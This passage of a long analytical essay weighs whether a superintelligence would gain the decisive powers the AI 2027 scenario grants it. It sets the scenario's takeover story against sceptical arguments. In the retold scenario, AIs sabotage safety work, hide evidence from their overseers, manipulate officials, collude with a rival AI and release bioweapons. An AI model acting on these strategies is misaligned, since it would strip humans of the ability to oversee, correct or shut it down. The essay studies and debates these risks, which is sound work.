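# Whether superintelligence would have the decisive powers AI 2027 grants it

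## What AI 2027 says superintelligence could do

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far outperforms even the most capable person at every kind of mental work. Nobody has built one, and people who expect one disagree about what it could do. Some think it would be a superb adviser and inventor but would still have to wait for factories, laboratories, voters and courts. Others think it could outmanoeuvre every government within a few years and that nobody could stop it.

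*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed statements of the second view, is a story about the progress of AI from mid-2025 to 2030, when, in one of two endings, an AI kills almost everyone. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group, published it on 3 April 2025. Millions of people have read it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast on the group's later work. Vice President JD Vance was one of them, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

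The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote a shorter forecast predicting sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024 after a public split and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had worked on AI policy; and Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and drew on comments from more than 100 people. The group says it aimed for predictive accuracy, and it doesn't recommend either of the scenario's two endings.

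AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever firm is ahead, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain builds models that are good at AI research and uses them to develop their successors, which it names Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. In September researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work, and in October a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself, and humans lose control. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against, engineers rebuild the AI so that they can read its reasoning, and a small American committee ends up controlling a superintelligence.

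### Four milestones in nine months

Automated AI research drives the plot. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure its effect with a progress multiplier, which compares the speed of algorithmic progress with and without AI help. At a multiplier of 10, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as its human researchers would make alone in ten. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take. It excludes the other half of AI progress, which comes from adding computing power and continues at its normal pace in the story. OpenBrain's multiplier of 10 in June 2027 therefore speeds up its overall progress only about fivefold.

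| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the race ending | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
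| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

AI 2027 heavily discounts raw labour, as the first row shows. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the scenario equates with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, because coding is just one part of research and adding more of it brings diminishing returns.

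A high multiplier also does not measure how much is left to discover. As Kokotajlo and colleagues note, if human researchers would have hit hard limits after ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would hit the same limits after 36.5 days. The leap from August to December 2027 therefore assumes both that AI research speeds up enormously and that a great deal of improvement remains to be found.

### The powers in the race ending

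In AI 2027, AIs gain dangerous skills well before superintelligence. By February 2027 Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at once. In July outside evaluators retrain Agent-3-mini, the cheap public version of Agent-3, on published data about biological weapons, and it proves alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. By August officials in Washington are asking whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack, and whether AI might undermine nuclear deterrence.

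In AI 2027, a superhuman AI researcher called Agent-4 appears in September 2027. A single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, so the group does a year of work every week. A shortage of chips for experiments limits the overall speedup in algorithmic progress to about 50-fold. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity, since no human can match it at hacking, and by then it plays a large part in OpenBrain's daily operations.

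Its successor, Agent-5, appears in November. At AI research, one copy is twice as far above the best human genius as that genius is above a typical OpenBrain scientist. In other fields, it can quickly teach itself to surpass the leading experts. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies, which share a single memory.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 first gains influence inside its own company. It has read the company's email and internal messages, and it is better at corporate politics than any group of humans. It works out which evidence would lead the oversight committee to restrict it and which would win it more freedom, then prevents the first kind from appearing and supplies the second. By December, leading members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military commanders are consulting it directly, many of them for hours a day. For them it is like having the best employee anyone has ever had, working at 100 times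 human speed. Agent-5 slants its advice and arranges trades of favours between politicians, but AI 2027 does not claim that it could talk every person into anything it wanted.

AI 2027 suggests that an open coup by Agent-5 in December 2027 might work, but humans could probably still shut it down, so it prefers to gain influence inside existing institutions. Yet AI 2027 also calls that December probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. On this account, humans decisively lose control because they trust the AI, before it has any significant robots or weapons. Officials then hand it physical power.

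In AI 2027's scenario, Agent-5 persuades the American military in 2028 that China is using its own AI to build drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises to deliver weapons that can withstand all of these within a few months. Commanders are uneasy but take humans out of the loop, and the Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive the usual rules. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the top human geniuses in every field. By the end of the year the zones produce a million new robots a month, and AI 2027 estimates that a fully autonomous version of this economy would double in size in about a year.

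By 2029 the United States and China have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them, bird-sized drones to hunt the insects, new missile interceptors, and missiles that are harder to intercept. The two superintelligences then propose a peace deal in which each country will replace its AI with Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor. Consensus-1 is supposed to care about the success of both nations, but it actually serves a bargain the two AIs have struck with each other.

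In AI 2027, Consensus-1 has no rival but does not attack humanity at first. Most diseases become curable and poverty ends. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and for about three months it expands around human settlements. In mid-2030, two and a half years after superintelligence arrives, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread without symptoms until almost everyone carries them, and then a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

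### The same powers in obedient hands

In AI 2027, these powers do not depend on the AI being hostile. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a new line of models, Safer-1 to Safer-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but its overseers can read its reasoning and would catch it plotting. From Safer-2 onwards, the models really serve the people in charge of them. Superintelligence still arrives, in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending.

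The AIs have similar abilities in the slowdown ending. In February 2028 researchers ask Safer-3 for an honest account of the most dangerous thing it could do. It replies with plans for a mirror-life organism (a microbe built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules) that would probably destroy the biosphere. With a state's resources, it could also easily outdo the CIA at mass influence campaigns. Robot production is on course to reach a million units a month by the middle of 2028, several months earlier than in the race ending. When American and Chinese leaders meet that June, the AIs on each side steer the talks. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests in China grow into a bloodless coup, which the superintelligences have planned for years and carry out with the help of drones. Similar upheavals follow elsewhere, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

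In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, China's AI is still misaligned and betrays its own government in a deal with Safer-4. Safer-4 is the stronger of the two AIs and reports faithfully to the White House. The two endings differ in who benefits. Once the American committee commands a superintelligence, its members could give up their power or lock it in, perhaps indefinitely, and Kokotajlo and colleagues find both outcomes plausible. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. A reader who is confident that engineers will solve alignment therefore still has reason to ask whether superintelligence would have these powers.

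### How firmly the authors hold it

Kokotajlo and colleagues write in the introduction to AI 2027 that much of the work "is guesswork". They regard the forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, the speed of the story is roughly their median guess, but they think progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

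From October 2027 onwards, AI 2027 guesses at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which it compares to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. It presents its plot as one of many branches explored, without particular attachment to it. It still gives a definite plot because the bare claim that a very intelligent system would find some way to win would have taught its writers and readers little.

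AI 2027's chess comparison supports its conclusion as well as qualifying its details. A spectator can be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves, so an error about drones or viruses need not overturn the conclusion. But in chess both players start with the same pieces, and only skill decides the game. Sceptics deny that a contest involving governments, factories and epidemics works that way, and the comparison cannot settle the matter.

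The title also makes the authors sound more certain about dates than they were. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

### Why the question has become pressing

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At the 65% rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Their forecasts also moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding had moved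 from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The larger shift in forecasts came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by that date had been less than 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

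That forecast relies heavily on one assessment of one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Lifland and colleagues wrote their update in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

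METR's broader tests point the same way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In METR's original plot, the horizon doubled every four months. The November update adds much longer tasks and shows some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Judgement lags behind, however. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. In AI 2027, too, judging which experiments are worth running is among the last research skills that AI acquires.

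AI 2027 puts four months between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, and this may be the weakest part of its timeline. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that full automation of AI research now looks much closer, but does not think it must set off an accelerating run to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. If Davidson's doubt proves right, governments may have years after 2027 to work out what a superintelligence could do to them, whereas the scenario's timeline would give them until spring 2028 at the latest.

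## When a capability becomes decisive power

How much a superintelligence could do to a government depends on more than its intelligence. People arguing about AI 2027 often conflate skill, advantage, power and decisive power.

Skill is how well a system performs a task. Advantage is the gap between its skill and that of its rivals, so it shrinks when they catch up. Power is the ability to change what happens in the world. It takes skill, but also resources such as money and machines, a position from which to act, and the trust of people who will follow advice or orders. Decisive power is the ability to impose an outcome on everyone else, including states, and to withstand any response.

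A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat every human player, but this gives it no power, because nothing outside the game depends on the result. In AI 2027, Agent-5 has power by December 2027 because officials rely on its advice. It doesn't yet have decisive power, because humans still lead in physical capabilities and hold nuclear weapons. AI 2027 explains that Agent-5 therefore cares more about reliability than speed. It loses almost nothing by waiting a few years, whereas a failed coup might let humans stop it for good.

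### Bostrom's superpowers

The idea of decisive power owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their fate depends on us because we have cleverer brains. Bostrom argues that our fate could come to depend on a cleverer machine in the same way. He calls a lead in technology and other resources a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is large enough for complete world domination.

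In *Superintelligence 7*, Grace (2014) led an online reading group on the book, whose members disagreed about how large an advantage would have to be to become decisive. On one estimate they discussed, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader thought a smaller gain might be enough, since the team might only need to control a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that governments would be more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than to be defeated by it. He thought the one realistic exception would be if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, because a company with 0.01% of the world's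 resources could then end up with 90%.

The group's next instalment, *Superintelligence 8*, lists the six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thought an AI might use to take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. AI 2027 sets a much lower bar for superintelligence, because it compares an AI with the best single human at each task. A system could be much better than the best human hacker and still lose to all the world's security teams working together. The scenario relies on hundreds of thousands of copies, thinking at many times human speed, to close that gap.

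### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that numbers alone could give AIs decisive power. He imagined an AI, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, but nothing more. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimated that the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

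Humans could switch off the data centres. Karnofsky expected the AIs to prepare for this by recruiting human allies to buy property and servers for them, or by hiding their activity on company machines behind normal-looking work. He also doubted that competition between AI companies would protect anyone, since rival companies' AIs might cooperate against humans.

Karnofsky's argument assumes that a large workforce gets results in proportion to its size, but AI 2027 itself heavily discounts the value of extra coders, which is a reason to doubt that. Extra workers help most with work that splits into many separate tasks, such as searching software for flaws, and much less when everyone is waiting for the same experiment or factory. His argument does weaken the sceptical reply that AI is safe because it will never be a genius at politics or weapons design. AI that could match ordinary professionals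 in very large numbers could still be dangerous.

### The argument in three premises

AI 2027 tells a story, but its story rests on an argument with three premises.

| Premise | How it could fail | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence outperforms humans in some field | Skill in the fields that matter meets a ceiling near the human level | How far intelligence can go; Persuading ordinary people |
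| That skill converts into control that humans cannot take back | Laboratories, factories and institutions slow the conversion, or humans keep a way to shut the AI down | How fast thinking becomes working technology; Winning the trust of officials; Hacking; Biological weapons; New weapons; Building a robot workforce |
| Nobody of comparable strength stops it | Rival AIs or defences prepared in advance hold it back | Rival AIs and defensive technology |

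The first premise is easy to satisfy, as the chess program shows. The argument depends mostly on the second, because the skill must be one that brings control. The third depends on the outcome of the race between companies. In the original scenario, OpenBrain is well ahead of its American competitors, and the Chinese AI joins the conspiracy. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026) removes OpenBrain's large lead and gives it two American rivals only a month behind.

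### The American bomb, 1945 to 1949

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. He writes that a country that has them and is willing to use them automatically wins every conflict with a country that has none. The United States was in that position from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it could catch up.

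Those four years don't fit the claim well. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan to put nuclear technology under an international agency, blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and built its own bomb. The monopoly gave the United States a great deal of power but did not let it dictate outcomes, at least while it was unwilling to attack.

Grace's readers disagreed about whether an attack would have succeeded, which nobody can settle because the United States never tried one. One thought that bombing Soviet cities and then quickly building more bombs could have given the United States control of the world. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941–42, and guessed that it would have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

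Sceptics can fairly say that even a nuclear monopoly did not give the United States decisive power. But American restraint explains part of that, and a hostile AI might not share it. One of Grace's readers suggested that an AI indifferent to risk might accept a gamble on world domination that no government would take. In AI 2027, however, Agent-5 and Consensus-1 wait for years until they are almost certain to win.

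### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro defeated the Inca empire in the 1530s with an even smaller force. In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo used these conquests to criticize what he saw as a simplistic model of military takeover, in which a conqueror has to be stronger than all its opponents combined.

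Kokotajlo attributes the Spaniards' success to a moderate lead in technology and much more experience of this kind of war. They knew when to take hostages, when they could get away with breaking their word, and how to find allies. By his account, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. He therefore thinks an AI takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of which has an AI adviser that ends up in charge. AI 2027 uses the same example. Its defence officials worry less about what a rogue AI could do alone than about what it could do in alliance with a foreign adversary, as Cortés allied with the city-state of Tlaxcala.

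One serious caveat is that smallpox and other Old World diseases killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, and writers such as Jared Diamond and Alfred Crosby give them a large part in the outcome. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three histories. He also points to Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 without any help from disease. Another caveat is that, as Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, Spanish accounts presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the native population, so they are poor evidence of how clever the Spaniards were compared with their opponents.

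The conquests do refute the simple model, because they show that a small force with modest advantages can win if it finds a divided society and turns one part against another. We can't infer from them how often this works, because Cortés is better known than the adventurers who failed. Japan faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s, but it modernised its army and economy and kept its independence. Governments today have no experience of superintelligence, just as the Aztecs had none of Spaniards, but they have had much more warning.

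### Why the cleverest people rarely rule

Von Neumann was one of the cleverest people of the twentieth century and had the ear of the American government, but the government did not launch the war he wanted. Few rulers are the cleverest people in their countries. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. He points out that our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare with us as a human does with a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant compared with a mouse.

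AI 2027 answers the first point well. Its superintelligence, Agent-5, excels at politics too, so it should be compared with the best politicians, not with mathematicians. It can also advise many officials at once, which von Neumann could not do.

But able politicians also lose elections, wars and the loyalty of their own parties. Other people control money, votes and soldiers, and can refuse to cooperate. The reply therefore makes it plausible that a superintelligence would have more influence than any human adviser, but it doesn't show that this influence would be irreversible, as the second premise requires.

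### Many obstacles or many routes

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, accepts that an AI might overcome any single obstacle to seizing military power. But Steckler, whose experience as an Army aviation officer informed GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, thinks a takeover is unlikely because so many conditions must be met. The AI would have to want power and be able to defeat or deter armed forces, and humans would have to be careless enough to let it. He adds that physical bottlenecks would take time to clear, and that the world would grow more alert to the danger in the meantime.

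Others think that a more powerful AI needs only one plan that works. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied to another sceptic, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly AI could foil any particular strategy, such as a biological attack, by preparing for it. But he expected a more powerful AI to think of something the defenders had missed or to sabotage their countermeasures. He conceded that real events would probably be messier than AI 2027, but thought the AI would still be more capable and in a stronger position.

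The physicist Kaveh (2026) thinks chess is the wrong model for such a contest. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however clever the planner.

A simple calculation shows why the two camps disagree so much. If an AI must overcome five independent obstacles and has a 0.5 chance with each, its chance of overcoming all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If it instead has five independent routes to power, each with a 0.2 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Nobody has measured these probabilities. They only illustrate how much depends on whether the AI must overcome every obstacle or needs just one route to work.

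Independence is a poor assumption for both the obstacles and the routes. An AI good enough to win over the generals is probably also good enough to deceive its own developers, so overcoming one obstacle makes overcoming the next more likely. The routes share weaknesses, since biological weapons, drones and robot factories all require physical work that people might notice, and shutting down the data centres could stop all of them at once.

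Suppose there is an even chance that the AI is far ahead of its opponents, and that it overcomes each obstacle with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. The average is still 0.5, but the chance of overcoming all five obstacles rises to about 30%. Now suppose each route works with probability 0.4 if the AI is far ahead and never works otherwise. The average is still 0.2, but the chance that at least one of the five routes works falls to about 46%.

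| | Independent | Partly linked | Completely linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five obstacles overcome (0.5 each) | 3% | 30% | 50% |
| At least one of five routes works (0.2 each) | 67% | 46% | 20% |

The two pictures are also compatible, because each route has its own obstacles. Steckler himself describes three approaches: taking over existing weapons, building new ones, and persuading or threatening armed forces into standing down. If an AI had five independent routes, each with five independent obstacles that it had a 50% chance of overcoming, its chance of succeeding by at least one route would be about 15%.

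Even that assumes the AI can try every route. A failed coup or botched biological attack would alert governments, and the AI might not get a second attempt. In that case, having several routes helps it only by letting it choose the best one. The AI's lead and its ability to survive a failure matter more than the number of obstacles or routes.

### Which powers the story needs

Some of the powers in AI 2027, such as superpersuasion, aren't essential to the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and Alexander agrees that ruling out superpersuasion would change little. Agent-5's case is easy to make because the oversight committee decided months earlier that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind.

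With this concession, the argument no longer needs one extraordinary power, but it depends more on ordinary trust. A lobbyist succeeds with people who are already inclined to agree. If officials had clear evidence that Agent-5 was hostile, or did not fear China, lobbyist-level persuasion would probably not be enough.

The biological weapons are also unnecessary for the takeover. By the time Consensus-1 uses them to kill humanity in 2030, it already has decisive power, because it has captured the political institutions and everyone knows that the machines would win a fight. The insect-sized drones and new missiles matter mostly because fear of such weapons persuades both governments to hand control of their forces to AI.

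Robots are harder to replace, because an AI that kills or defies its human workers needs some other way to run power stations and repair its computers. Until it has one, it can rule only through people, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027 when it directs human builders in the economic zones in 2028 through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. A slower robot build-out would therefore delay the scenario's extinction but might not prevent a loss of control.

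The AI 2027 scenario requires that people in authority keep trusting the AI while it gathers power and that no comparable rival oppose it. If those people stop trusting it early, Agent-5 has to fight while humans can still shut it down.

An obedient superintelligence would need less than a hostile one, which must first get control of people. A president or company head already holds a position that many people obey, so the hard part for them may be getting control of the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how a leader who had that control could replace subordinates with loyal AIs, get masterful political advice that competitors can't, and perhaps stage a military coup once AI-controlled drones and robots are stronger than the human army. They do not think this is inevitable, since developers could train military AIs to refuse to help with coups and governments could share powerful systems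 widely.

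## How far intelligence can go: ceilings on prediction and skill

Machines already beat every human at chess, but outperforming people in the fields that bring control, such as strategy, politics and weapons design, may be harder. Some tasks have a ceiling on performance that no amount of added intelligence can exceed. If skilled humans are already close to the ceiling in these fields, a superintelligence would gain little by being cleverer.

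Noughts and crosses has a skill ceiling that most children reach. Two careful players always draw, so no machine could do better than a bright ten-year-old. Strictly speaking, then, nothing could meet AI 2027's definition of superintelligence, which requires outperforming humans at every cognitive task. The game itself is unimportant, but people disagree about how many important tasks resemble it.

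### Limits in the player and limits in the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for low ceilings in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think worries about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have inherited better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

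In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers are far better than humans at chess, and they attribute this to speed. They argue that chess rewards long chains of fast calculation, which brains do badly, but few other important tasks do. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast parts and leave humans in charge of the whole. In a talk of the same title, Narayanan contrasted chess with writing, which leaves limited room for improvement, and with medical research, which is limited mainly by a lack of knowledge that has to come from experiments.

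Narayanan and Kapoor's boldest claim, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, is that trained humans are already near the limit set by "irreducible error" in forecasting and persuasion. Irreducible error is the error that remains because the world itself is partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

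*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, agrees that irreducible error exists but sees no reason why it should start exactly where human skill ends. The best performer in a city of a million people will usually outdo the best in a village of 100, and better methods keep raising the record. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to measure how well people forecast events, and he later identified "superforecasters", a small group who beat the previous best. The forecasting website Metaculus then found better ways to combine many people's predictions. Someone looking for the ceiling in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits, and in 2010 at the level of a single superforecaster. The paper compares treating the best human performance as the ceiling to timing the fastest human sprinter at 25 miles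 an hour and deciding that nothing in the universe can go faster.

A car can outrun a sprinter because it isn't limited by legs. Similarly, an AI could do far better than human forecasters if their errors come from reading too little, getting tired or misjudging the odds. Extra intelligence won't help when a forecast is wrong because the election will turn on a scandal that has not happened yet. The history of forecasting shows that people had many faults to correct, but not how many are left, and the AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may not have much room for improvement.

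Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale, particularly across species. The AI 2027 group answers with a 2017 spoof by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, who used the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, but it doesn't show how much a mind that far ahead could achieve in a particular field.

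Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. This limits how far their claim applies to AI 2027, where the AIs gain physical power largely by getting control of armed forces.

### What chaos puts out of reach

For some tasks, physics can show that a ceiling exists. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examines chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. It considers a mind with unlimited computing power that must still obey the laws of physics.

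Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every *d* days. An initial measurement error *e* grows to *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size *E*, which happens at time

*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*).

The forecast horizon *T* therefore grows only with the logarithm of precision. If errors double every *d* days, measuring *k* times more precisely adds *d* × log₂ *k* days. With a doubling time of two days, measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds 2 × log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about 40.

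Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. An error the size of an atom therefore grows to the size of a bumper after 12 bounces. Measuring the position 1,000 times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. Thermal and quantum noise prevent anyone from reducing the error to zero, so no intelligence could predict the fiftieth bounce.

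Weather forecasts have run into the same problem. After about 10 days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place, according to Heninger and Johnson. Short-range forecasts have improved at a steady rate for decades, but Heninger and Johnson suspect that this took exponentially more computing power, because each extra day is much harder to predict than the last.

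They suggest that chaos may also protect people from manipulation. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows whether the brain as a whole mostly does. If it does, a superintelligence could not foresee exactly how someone would respond to everything it said, so precise, long-term control would be harder. It would be unable to control people like puppets, but it could still influence them, as advertisers and politicians do without predicting anyone exactly.

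Chaos also matters less to someone who can choose what to rely on. Good pinball players score most of their points from the parts of the table where they can predict the ball. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader argued that a well-behaved AI would make plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* extends the point to takeover. It accepts that chaos limits a superintelligence but disputes that these limits would save humanity.

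A planner can also adjust its plans as conditions change. A ship's captain can't know the weather a month ahead, but can still avoid storms by using a regularly updated three-day forecast. An AI that thinks at 50 times human speed could revise its plans much more often than its opponents. Chaos is a bigger obstacle to plans that nobody can adjust after they start, such as releasing a pathogen. In AI 2027, Agent-5 mostly works through daily advice, which it can adjust.

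### Planning over years

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expected AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but they think unpredictability limits strategy in particular. People can judge a program, a bridge design or a scientific paper on its merits once it is finished. But it takes years to learn whether a company's strategy works, and in that time thousands of people react to it in ways nobody can foresee. Beyond a certain time horizon, even the best analyst predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb.

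They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect AI engineers to be far better than unaided human ones, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage. A human executive can check an adviser's suggestion if the adviser explains how it will raise sales. An AI executive's scheme might be more like a chess sacrifice that pays off 30 moves later, and the board would have to trust it blindly. They think a conflict with a hostile AI should be pictured the same way, because its human opponents would have AI tools of their own.

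Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Male doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, the heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. Yet those company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if quick, accurate thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the average.

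The same figures can support the other side, because scores rose with firm size, as we would expect if intelligence mattered more in bigger jobs. The heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored about 0.4 standard deviations above average, those with 25 to 249 employees 0.6, and those with more 0.85. The test also measured only one kind of ability, whereas leaders need charm, stamina and connections too. Most importantly, we can infer little about a mind far outside the human range from differences between Swedish men.

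In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace questions whether individual intelligence gave humans their power. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American benefits from the discoveries of many generations and from living among people who cooperate on a huge scale. Within modern society, intelligence brings only modest rewards. By Grace's rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with von Neumann's help.

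Grace's argument works well against a single AI somewhat cleverer than a person, but less well against AI 2027, where the copies of Agent-5 together resemble a whole society of experts. Grace allows for this, since she thinks AIs would probably be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and working together. But she also points out that humans could refuse to give an AI legal rights, money or an influential job, however clever it was.

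### Beating an opponent without reaching the ceiling

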